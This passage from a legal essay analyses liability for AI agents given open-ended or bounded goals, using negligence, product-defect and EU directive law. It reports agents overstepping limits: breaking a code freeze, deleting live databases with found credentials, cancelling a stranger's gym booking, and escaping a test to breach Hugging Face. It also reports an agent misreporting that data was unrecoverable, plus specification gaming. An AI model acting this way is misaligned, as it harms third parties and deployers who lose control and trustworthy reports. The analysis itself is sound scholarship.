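A freeze is about as narrow as an instruction can be, since the agent complies by doing nothing. The agent broke the freeze anyway, so giving it a narrower job than building an app would probably not have helped. Narrower permissions would have helped. Replit announced within days that it would separate development from live data, and its current documentation says that agent sessions use the development database.

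The second incident did more damage to outsiders. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

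To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. One command deleted the live database and apparently its backups in nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

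Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had complained that every Railway token carried full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, some limited to one project or environment. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which to pick. Until that week, a deletion through this route took effect immediately, though the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended that delay to this route.

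The staging job had an end, so PocketOS hadn't set an open-ended goal in the usual sense. The goal was closer to "collect all 200 invoices in full", because the agent couldn't finish without getting past an obstacle. An instruction to stop and report any failed login might have prevented the deletion, but the agent already had written rules against unrequested destructive commands and broke them. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have protected the live data whatever the agent's goal.

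Suppose a rental firm sued PocketOS over its lost Saturday. As a customer, it could establish a duty more easily than a stranger could, although its contract might limit what it could claim. On breach, PocketOS could reply, following Crane's account, that it had used a leading model, written safety rules and followed the vendors' recommended setup. The rental firm would point to the token left where an agent could read it, the lack of human approval, and PocketOS's own latest usable backup, which was three months old. An emergency stop button would hardly have helped, since the incident took nine seconds. None of these arguments would require the court to consider whether the goal was too broad.

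These are only two cases, and both involve software development, where one command can destroy a company's records. An agent that negotiates or chases debts can do harm with permissions it obviously needs, such as permission to send email. The wording of the goal is likely to matter more in that kind of work.

### Custom and standards while practice is still forming

A defendant can help its case by showing that it did what others in the trade do, but that isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that two tugboats were unfit for their voyage because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though carrying radios wasn't yet general practice. He reasoned that a whole trade might be slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, following a recognised technical standard helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee success, while breaking one is usually good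 evidence of carelessness.

For agents, such norms are only starting to form, and SaaStr has called for shared security standards like those for cloud computing. Until they exist, changes like Replit's and Railway's will probably matter more. A deployer that gave an agent unrestricted access to live data in 2024 might have argued that nobody knew better, but that would be much harder to argue now that separate databases and delayed deletion are known to work and cost little.

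However, practice is developing mainly around permissions and supervision. Crane's minimum requirements include confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups kept elsewhere. SaaStr's include separate environments, human approval for critical operations, and full logs. Neither list requires deployers to give agents goals with an end. A claimant who relied on custom could therefore more easily show that the supplier gave its agent too much access than too broad a goal.

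If a standard called for firms to put a limit on effort or spending in every agent's instructions, a claimant could point to a missing limit, and the court would no longer have to assess the value of the open-ended goal. That might be enough to raise the probability of the supplier being found in breach above three-quarters.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and rejected it.

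California has since ruled out a version of this defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

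The change is smaller than it sounds. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the barred argument. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, feared it would impose strict liability, but the Assembly committee replied that the basis for liability would not change. The caterer would still have to prove the supplier was careless.

An open-ended goal is likely to cause the most argument over foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and don't require it to have foreseen each step. It may not help the supplier, then, to say that nobody would have predicted an invoicing agent switching off a refrigerator. An open-ended goal makes the particular step harder to predict, but it also makes the agent more likely to do something the deployer never considered.

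That danger is familiar. The Assembly committee's analysis retells a well-known case in which a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles, hit other boats and caught fire because that earned more points than winning. It compares the problem to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. A firm that tells an agent to maximise something will find it difficult to claim in 2026 that it could not have foreseen such behaviour.

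Comparative fault could matter more to the supplier's decision than the barred defence. Suppose a court is certain to find the choice of an open-ended goal careless but assigns 30% of the blame to the developer. The supplier then bears 28 of the 40 in expected harm, and the open-ended agent yields 47, again more than the bounded one. PocketOS could similarly argue that Cursor and Railway share the blame.

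### Vicarious liability and the scope of the job

Some scholars want to extend vicarious liability to AI agents. This rule makes employers liable for torts (civil wrongs) that their employees commit at work. Under the extended rule, a deployer would be liable for anything its agent did that would be a tort if a person did it, no matter how careful the deployer had been.

The breadth of the goal directly affects liability under this rule. The Restatement of Agency, a widely used summary of US law, says an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In Ramakrishnan's example, an agent sent to buy party supplies gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Holding the user liable for that would stretch the rule a long way. But if the user had told the agent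 to keep a business profitable, almost any fraud that brought in money would serve the user's purpose.

The supplier's cash-recovery agent was plainly acting within its job when it switched off the refrigerator to make a shop pay. The supplier couldn't escape liability by showing that it had forbidden such tactics, because an employee who disobeys instructions while doing the employer's work usually remains within the scope of employment. By the same reasoning, Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's safety rules wouldn't have put the deletions outside the agents' jobs.

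Vicarious liability thus favours bounded agents without requiring a court to decide that a broad goal was careless. It would also fill the gap for fraud against strangers. It might favour narrow goals too much, since the victim of the party-supplies agent would recover nothing from the user. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of rogue AI systems would argue that the AI had acted outside its duties. AB 316 doesn't mention that argument.

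Ramakrishnan opposes relying on the rule, mainly as it would apply to developers. He sees little difficulty in treating an agent's fraud as an intentional wrong, but thinks courts will struggle to say when software has been negligent. Comparing its error rate with that of competent professionals stops working once nearly all professionals use the same model. For other jobs, such as running an entire smart home, there may be no human equivalent. This problem is serious for general-purpose models but less serious for many deployed agents. A court has a fair idea of how a credit controller should behave, and a competent engineer would check a storage volume's contents before deleting it.

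Courts may not accept the analogy with employees. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for its own carelessness.

### Letting a jury infer carelessness from what the agent did

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine within negligence. If an AI model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the claimant but wouldn't have to. Many US states already allow a similar inference when a product obviously malfunctions, and courts have long let juries infer negligence from accidents that don't normally happen without it.

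He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. Deleting a live database during a freeze would probably meet the second definition, while sending a fortieth payment reminder would probably meet neither.

The aim is to help claimants who can't find or afford an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many specialists outside the AI companies used to work for them, still have friends or shares there, or depend on them for access to models. Without expert evidence, a claimant may be unable to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

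Because the proposal is directed at developers, it would affect the supplier mainly through the price of the agent. That price would encourage a narrower goal only if it were lower for narrower goals. The proposal would also give developers a reason to make the model itself less likely to commit fraud or destroy data, which would make open-ended goals less dangerous.

Courts could extend the inference to deployers. Suppose that claimants now prove breach in half of the cases where the supplier's open-ended agent does harm, and that extending the inference raises this share to nine in ten. The value of the open-ended agent would fall from 55 to 39. The supplier would then switch to the bounded agent, which would yield at least 43 even if the supplier had to pay for all the harm that agent did.

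The inference would apply to any agent that behaved badly enough, however narrow its goal. It would apply to Lemkin's agent, even though that agent's last instruction was to change nothing. A bounded goal would therefore benefit a deployer only to the extent that it made such behaviour less common.

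## An open-ended goal as a design defect

A negligence claim against the supplier depends on how the supplier behaved, whereas a design-defect claim depends on the product and is usually brought against the developer. Suppose the supplier buys a ready-made collections agent instead of writing its own instruction. The developer has put "recover as much cash as possible" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the product, so every customer's copy has the same open-ended goal. If that goal counts as a defect, the developer owes damages to the people its customers' agents injure, which gives it a reason to sell a bounded version instead.

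### Whether an agent is a product

US product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. As Ramakrishnan reports, a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In the lawsuits over social media addiction, a federal court in California treated certain platform features as products in 2023. That same year, a California state court refused to treat the platforms as products but let negligence claims proceed.

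The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal trial court in Florida decided in May 2025. A mother sued the company after her son Sewell, a minor who used its chatbot characters, died by suicide. She complained about what the characters had said to him and about the app's design, including its lack of age checks and the human mannerisms it gave the characters. The company argued that it provided a service, but the court held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

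That distinction should help people who complain about what an agent did, because an action such as switching off a refrigerator is hard to describe as an expression of ideas. A false threat in a reminder email is closer to the content that the court set aside, although the victim could still challenge the design that produced it.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, interprets *Garcia* as extending the social media reasoning to standalone AI systems. But the court decided only whether the case could go ahead. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Ramakrishnan still considers the question unsettled.

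A more autonomous agent could fall outside product law. Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, and that negligence combined with vicarious liability may then suit them better.

US product liability also applies only to products that somebody sells or distributes. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI company keeps a model to itself and uses it as a sales agent. If the agent injures someone, the victim has a negligence claim but no product liability claim. The same would be true if the supplier had built its own collections agent.

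Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. In August 2026 Axios described federal AI legislation as slow-moving and named the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images, as the main AI-specific federal law so far.

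### Two tests for a defective design

If the collections agent is a product, US courts have two main tests for whether its design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. Herbosch notes that some courts use one test and others consider both, and that neither requires perfect safety.

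The caterer may have trouble meeting the consumer expectations test, even though no ordinary buyer expects invoicing software to switch off a refrigerator. Developers can lower buyers' expectations by describing the risks, as Herbosch points out. The caterer also never bought the agent, and Ramakrishnan thinks the test works badly for bystanders. He cites a federal appeals case in which the court rejected a claim by victims of a weapon made from fertiliser, because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, the caterer would have to show what suppliers expect of a collections agent, and a supplier that bought one for its persistence may expect it to be fairly aggressive.

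The test also depends little on how broad the agent's goal is. A bounded agent that switched off the refrigerator would surprise the buyer just as much. Developers would therefore have a reason to prevent shocking behaviour, but no specific reason to give their agents an end point.

The risk-utility test comes closer. Its leading formulation, section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, defines a design as defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Showing that a safer design existed is therefore necessary but not enough. Herbosch compares the test to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. His examples of alternative designs include different training data and an interface that makes human oversight easier.

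### The bounded agent as the safer alternative

A bounded agent is a convenient alternative design for a claimant to propose because it needs no technical advance, only a change to one instruction with the same model and tools. The caterer, for example, could propose a limit of three reminders without explaining how the model works. Claimants often face a much harder task. In Herbosch's example of a self-driving car crash, the victim would have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular kind of crash, and testing for every kind may be impossible.

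In the base figures, the bounded agent produces 30 less value per task than the open-ended one but causes 38 less expected harm, so a court that accepted those figures should find the open-ended design defective. If the bounded agent produced 40 less value, the court should not find the open-ended design defective, even though it would still cause twenty times as much expected harm as the bounded one.

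The outcome depends heavily on the value figure, so it matters who has to prove it. Under section 2(b), the claimant must show that the alternative was reasonable. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires the claimant to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a jury can't decide whether the bounded agent gives up 30 or 40, the caterer loses under section 2(b) but wins in California. The California rule seems better suited to this dispute because the developer is more likely than the caterer to know how much cash its agents recover.

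The harm figure is also hard to establish. An expert could run the same model in a simulation with each goal and compare the results. But the open-ended agent causes a large loss only once in 2,500 tasks, so even 25,000 simulated tasks would produce about ten such losses.

A court also has to judge the design across all the developer's customers. Suppose half of them would give up 30 by switching to a bounded agent and the other half would give up 50. On average they would give up 40, which is more than the 38 of harm avoided, so the bounded agent fails as an alternative even though it is the better design for half the customers.

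The developer could instead sell an agent that is bounded by default and let customers remove the limit. If only the customers who lose 50 under the limit removed it, this product would be better than either fixed design. But a customer who pays for none of the harm gains 30 by removing the limit, even when society loses 8. The adjustable product works as intended only if customers are liable for the harm or tend to keep the default.

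The Restatement's commentary leaves open the possibility of liability even without an alternative design for products with low social value and a high degree of danger. An agent that recovers unpaid bills is unlikely to be such a product.

### A safer version or a different product

The developer could reply that an agent limited to three reminders is a different product, because customers were paying for persistence. Herbosch gives this reply some support when he says that a substitute without the unique advantages of an AI tool may not count as a reasonable alternative. He is discussing substitutes that don't use AI, but a developer could extend the reasoning to a less capable agent.

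New York's highest court accepted a similar argument about cigarettes in *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2008). The claimants argued that the company should have sold cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. They lost because they hadn't shown that smokers would find those cigarettes an acceptable substitute.

A cigarette has no function apart from the smoker's enjoyment, but a collections agent has a job that a bounded version can also do. In the example, the bounded agent provides 50 of the 80 in value. The other 30 may come partly from a well-timed fourth reminder and partly from making unauthorised threats and disconnecting refrigerators. A court would have good reason not to count money from unlawful pressure as a benefit of the design. If that money is 10 of the 30, switching to the bounded agent loses only 20 of legitimate value.

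The claimant can also propose a looser limit, such as letting the agent send unlimited reminders for 60 days but then requiring it to pass any unpaid invoices to a person. If this agent produces 70 of value and 12 of expected harm, the limit reduces value by 10 and expected harm by 28. This agent is also bounded, and a developer would find it much harder to describe as a different product.

The developer's argument is more persuasive when the work has no natural end. For example, a security agent wouldn't be safer if it stopped watching a network after a week. For a product like that, a claimant would do better to propose narrower permissions or closer supervision.

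### When the customer writes the goal

In the original example, the supplier wrote the open-ended instruction itself, so the developer could say its design contained no such goal. Gabison and Xian point out that developers can't anticipate how customers will deploy their agents and may not want to accept a risk they can't quantify. They think developers and customers should divide the liability by contract once courts and legislators have settled the underlying rules. Such a contract may work between the developer and the supplier, but the caterer isn't a party to it.

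The developer still decides how the agent handles an open-ended instruction, just as the maker of a power saw decides whether to fit a guard even though customers choose what to cut. For example, the agent could ask the customer for a stopping point or apply a default spending limit. A claimant could argue that the missing limit is the defect. That claim would be much weaker if the product came with a limit and the supplier had switched it off.

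A design-defect claim is also harder to make against a general-purpose model, because the model has no single goal and many companies build different agents on it. Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt can plausibly count as part of a model's design. That suggests aiming the claim at the finished agent, whose system prompt sets a particular goal, rather than at the underlying model.

*Garcia* shows one way a plaintiff might hold the company that supplied the model liable. The court also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Under the Florida rule the court applied, a component maker is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in an integration that made the product defective.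 A model developer that helped a customer build an open-ended collections agent might meet the second condition, but one that merely offered its model to the public probably wouldn't.

### Tendencies that come from training

An agent may overreach even if neither the developer nor the customer told it to. Ramakrishnan describes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as "discovered rather than designed". Suppose the system prompt is faultless but the developer missed a dangerous tendency by testing too little. Ramakrishnan thinks asking a jury about an alternative design would then be confusing, or at best an indirect way of asking how much testing was reasonable. A negligence claim raises that question directly.

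Herbosch suggests treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. He reasons that if the product consists only of the finished model's parameters and operations, the training data resembles a component used to make it. The developer would then be liable no matter how careful it had been. He acknowledges that no established case law supports this.

If courts adopted that approach, the developer of a bounded agent could face strict liability for conduct that would not be a manufacturing defect in an open-ended one. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. A collections agent designed to stop after three reminders would therefore have a manufacturing defect if it sent forty, while an open-ended agent that sent forty would be working as designed.

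Training also affects how much safer the proposed alternative would be. Jason Lemkin's coding agent broke an explicit code freeze, so a claimant can't assume that an instruction to stop will work. The developer could instead use ordinary software to count the messages and cut the agent off at 600, whatever the model tried to do. This limit is easier to defend as an alternative design, but it restricts the agent's permissions as much as its goal.

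### Defects under the European directive

American law leaves doubt about whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats it as one, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as a way to adapt the rules to the digital age and the circular economy.

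The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date and may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, but an AI system that changes substantially through an update or continued learning counts as a new product from the date of the change.

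A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, which makes it better suited to bystanders than the American consumer test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design, presentation and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse
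- any ability to keep learning after its release
- the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it
- safety requirements and recalls
- the needs of its intended users

A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. But the existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, so the caterer couldn't win just by pointing to a bounded agent. Under the most relevant passage, which is in the recitals (the explanatory preamble), a manufacturer stays responsible for the resulting harm if a product's design lets it "develop unexpected behaviour". A court could easily apply this to an agent with an unlimited target and a free choice of methods. It could also apply it to a capable agent with a bounded goal, so the passage gives developers a reason to control unexpected behaviour of every kind.

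The directive also covers some firms that US product law leaves out. A firm that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, so a supplier that builds its own collections agent could be liable. So could a firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. It is unclear whether writing a prompt could count as a substantial change. A prompt that tells a collections agent to collect more probably wouldn't, but one that turns a general office assistant into an aggressive debt collector might.

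If the developer's product is defective, the supplier's reckless instruction doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. The company that provided the underlying model has a separate defence if the defect comes from the finished agent's design or from its maker's instructions. That defence would often protect a model developer when another company had built the open-ended goal into its own product.

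### Proof and defences in Europe

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product also counts as breaking a safety rule if it had no means of keeping logs that the law required.

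Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. If proving a defect or a causal link remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

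These rules could help a claimant obtain the system prompt and the developer's test results. They don't establish that an open-ended goal is a defect, and an agent that sends a fortieth reminder hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

A developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with the law, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may keep existing laws that remove the second defence, and may introduce new laws that do so for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it. A manufacturer can normally also argue that a defect arose after the product's release, but not if it came from software the manufacturer still controls, so most developers of cloud-based agents will be unable to use this defence.

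Developers can't exclude their liability to victims by contract, and member states can't cap it. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative. Victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

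### Who can claim, and for what

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of loss. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. Assuming that a defective agent caused each of the following losses, the results would be:

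| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A family's food spoils after an agent switches off its refrigerator | Yes |
| A caterer's stock spoils in the same way | No: the property is exclusively professional |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for any material loss, including recovery costs |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No: the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
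| An agent defrauds a pensioner of savings | No: the loss is purely financial |

The caterer may still have a claim under national negligence or contract law, which the directive leaves in place. But the new rules would not cover the main losses in the Replit and PocketOS incidents, or most of the harm that an invoicing agent is likely to cause.

This greatly weakens the incentive to sell bounded agents to businesses. Suppose the directive covers a tenth of the harm from each of the supplier's two agents, and the developer adds the exact cost of that harm to each agent's price. The open-ended agent becomes 4 more expensive per task and the bounded one 0.2. The supplier still gains more from the open-ended agent, 71 compared with 44.8. With no other liability, the directive would have to cover more than 79% of the harm before the supplier switched to the bounded agent.

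## Whether the law can see an agent's goal

A claimant who blames the breadth of an agent's goal has to show a court what the goal was. The caterer knows only that the refrigerator shut off. The supplier knows what it told its agent to do, and the developer knows how it trained the model. In a US civil case, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. Judges can refuse demands that would cost too much for the amount at stake, and can restrict who reads trade secrets. In Europe, the new product liability directive has its own disclosure duties.

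### Seven kinds of evidence

The evidence runs from what anyone can see to what nobody has written down.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Can a claimant get it? | Does it show whether the goal was bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The victim and the deployer | Yes, usually without a lawsuit | Hardly: both kinds of agent can cause the same loss |
| Permissions | The deployer and the services it connects to | Yes, from account settings and access records | No, only what the agent was able to do |
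| Written instruction | The deployer | Yes, if somebody saved it | Fairly well, if it states limits |
| System prompt | The developer of the agent product | Usually, perhaps under a confidentiality order | Fairly well for standing goals and limits |
| Trace | The deployer, the developer or a hosting company | Yes, if somebody kept it | Often best, but only for one task |
| Training objective | The model's developer | With difficulty, because of secrecy and cost | Weakly for a general-purpose model |
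| Learned tendencies | Nobody in readable form; the developer holds the model | Only by testing the same version of the model | Potentially well, but no accepted test exists |

The written instruction may not state an agent's whole goal. For example, the system prompt could tell the supplier's agent to stop after three reminders whatever the customer asks. Deployers who expect lawsuits will also word their instructions carefully. An agent told to "follow up overdue invoices" might behave exactly like one told to recover as much cash as possible.

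An agent's goal is harder to disguise in the trace, the record of its messages and tool calls, than in its instruction. If the agent sent three reminders, left 40 invoices unpaid and ended the task, its goal was probably bounded. If it tried a new tactic after every failure, the wording of the instruction matters much less. But a deployer that routinely deletes traces after a week may have no record left when somebody complains. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, which is one reason claimants ask early for records to be kept. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident in which its models broke into another company's servers.

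An agent's own explanations in the trace also need checking. Jason Lemkin's coding agent wrongly told him that his database couldn't be recovered.

The training objective is the measure of success that a developer uses to adjust a model. If a developer trains a system to raise one number, such as the time people spend on an app, the objective is nearly the same as the system's goal. But a general-purpose model learns from rewards on a huge variety of tasks, and the supplier's task probably wasn't one of them. The tendencies it learns may also differ from what the developer meant to reward. An expert has to run the model many times to find these tendencies, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a case reaches trial.

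### A broad goal with narrow permissions

Suppose the supplier tells its agent to recover as much cash as possible but only lets it save draft emails, which a credit controller reads before sending. If the controller catches every bad draft, nobody suffers a loss, so no court examines the goal.

That result is right for now, because the arrangement is fairly safe. The danger is that after a year without a complaint, the supplier may decide the agent can be trusted to send its own emails. The clean record was due to the permissions and the credit controller, so it is little evidence of what the agent will do without them.

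In a lawsuit the bias could go the other way, because a court that judged the agent by its instruction alone would overestimate the danger. If the credit controller carelessly sent a threatening draft, the claimant would read the instruction aloud, and it would sound reckless even though the supplier had taken a sensible precaution against the goal it stated.

### The fitness class

In August 2026 an Australian man known as Andrew told ABC News what his AI assistant had done to get him into gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he was using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model work with websites, calendars, email and payment services. He first asked it to book his morning workouts, and it found a way round the limit on how far ahead members could book. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the workaround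 reached months beyond the limit, while a passage from the ABC's report refers to classes several weeks ahead.

That passage appears in *AI Genie in the Wild*, a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), which also gives the second request. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked if the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then told Andrew that the cancellation had gone through and he was now third. Andrew asked it to reverse the change, but it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

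The account comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age found considerable public scepticism about it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, published a notice about the incident the next day, but based it on the ABC's report. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do such things, and noted that nobody had specified which model Andrew was using.

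If the story is accurate, both requests had a clear end. But a person can move up a waiting list only when somebody above them leaves, so the agent couldn't complete the second request through its own legitimate effort, the same flaw as in "collect all 200 invoices in full". A court that saw only the request would probably call it narrow and might not notice the flaw.

The trace is more revealing because it shows the agent discovering a flaw, using it against a stranger without asking, and only then reporting back. The agent also stopped to report after one removal, when it could presumably have cleared the rest of the queue. An agent with an unlimited goal would have had reason to continue. This suggests a bounded request with no limit on means, which simply dividing goals into bounded and open-ended would miss.

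Damages would reflect almost none of this. The other gym member lost a place in a queue and may never have learned why. Nobody is likely to sue over a gym class, though a business might well be liable under Australian law if it had been running the agent. According to the law firm guide Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, organisations there will probably be liable for their agents' acts in many cases, under negligence, consumer, contract or privacy law.

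OpenAI's incident, a few weeks earlier, was similar, but the victim could afford lawyers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the models' task as completing a benchmark test that measured their maximum ability in cyber attacks, so this task also had an end. Associated Press reporter Eric Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, writes that the system escaped its testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information it needed for the task.

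### A limit the model doesn't keep

Now suppose the supplier does everything right and tells its agent to send up to three reminders and then stop. The supplier doesn't know that the developer trained the model partly on simulated collections work and rewarded it whenever an invoice was paid. After the third reminder, the agent opens a second email account and writes again as the "legal department".

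The instruction and the system prompt both describe a bounded agent. The trace shows that the agent didn't act like one, but a single trace can't show whether this was a rare event or a consistent tendency. An expert could run the same task a hundred times and count how often the agent exceeded the limit, then change one detail at a time to find the cause. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar in October 2026, when it replayed an incident from its own testing to learn why a model had acted as it did.

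Strict liability would charge a customer's loss to the supplier, which had chosen the bounded goal. Suppose the tendency raises the bounded agent's expected harm from 2 to 15 per task but leaves the open-ended agent's at 40, because that agent was already pursuing its goal as hard as it could. If the supplier pays for all harm, it now gains 30 from the bounded agent and 35 from the open-ended one, so it picks the open-ended one. The rule is still working correctly, because the bounded goal was worth less than it appeared. The supplier would do better to look for another model.

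Under negligence, the supplier would probably owe nothing, because it set a limit and had no reason to expect the agent to ignore it. The customer would have to sue the developer, and would need the two hardest kinds of evidence to get.

### Ayres and Balkin: agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer meant to do. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that he saw no indication that the AI companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He thinks that even if an agent can intend something, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company. An agent's autonomy could then protect its owner from rules that would apply to a human employee who did the same thing, and perhaps to the employer too.

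In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law stop looking for actual intentions in AI programs, since present programs, at least, don't have intentions as people do. The law already has two ways to do without them. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as having intended it, or it can compare conduct with an outside standard, such as reasonable care. They would use both. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the people who design, maintain or use it would have to act reasonably.

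Where the law now requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, Ayres and Balkin would require only that the people behind an AI program failed to take reasonable care. Where people already face a stricter test, such as negligence, strict liability or a trustee's duty of the highest care, the same test would apply to the program. Ayres and Balkin reason that rules about intention exist largely to protect human freedom, since a speaker who fears liability for an honest mistake may keep quiet, and that a program has no freedom to protect. But the people who build and use programs do, and a developer who fears liability might block useful output along with harmful output.

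In the gym case, a court following this approach would presume that the agent meant to remove the other member, and then ask whether Andrew and the makers of his software acted reasonably. It would need to consider his request and what people knew about such agents in August 2026. Andrew could say that he had asked only whether something was possible. Somebody who made the same request a month later, after the publicity, would have less of an excuse.

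The approach does take written goals into account. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice, the state of mind that US defamation law requires when the victim is a public figure, if someone wrote a prompt to get defamatory material regardless of whether it was true. By similar reasoning, an instruction to "recover as much cash as possible" is evidence of what the supplier should have foreseen. They also want the law to cover the risks of choosing to use AI at all, which economists would call a matter of activity level. But their worked examples are about defamation and copyright, and give little idea of how a court should judge a goal that is lawful but too broad.

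English law may be heading in a similar direction. A statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, focuses on human decisions and system testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The statement isn't binding, but it says businesses can be liable for harm they didn't intend.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the idea of intention but would have courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not give the system any rights or duties. They rely partly on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed new strategies, so evidence about goals would count for more than it does under Ayres and Balkin's approach.

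### Operational Agency: goals as evidence of human intent

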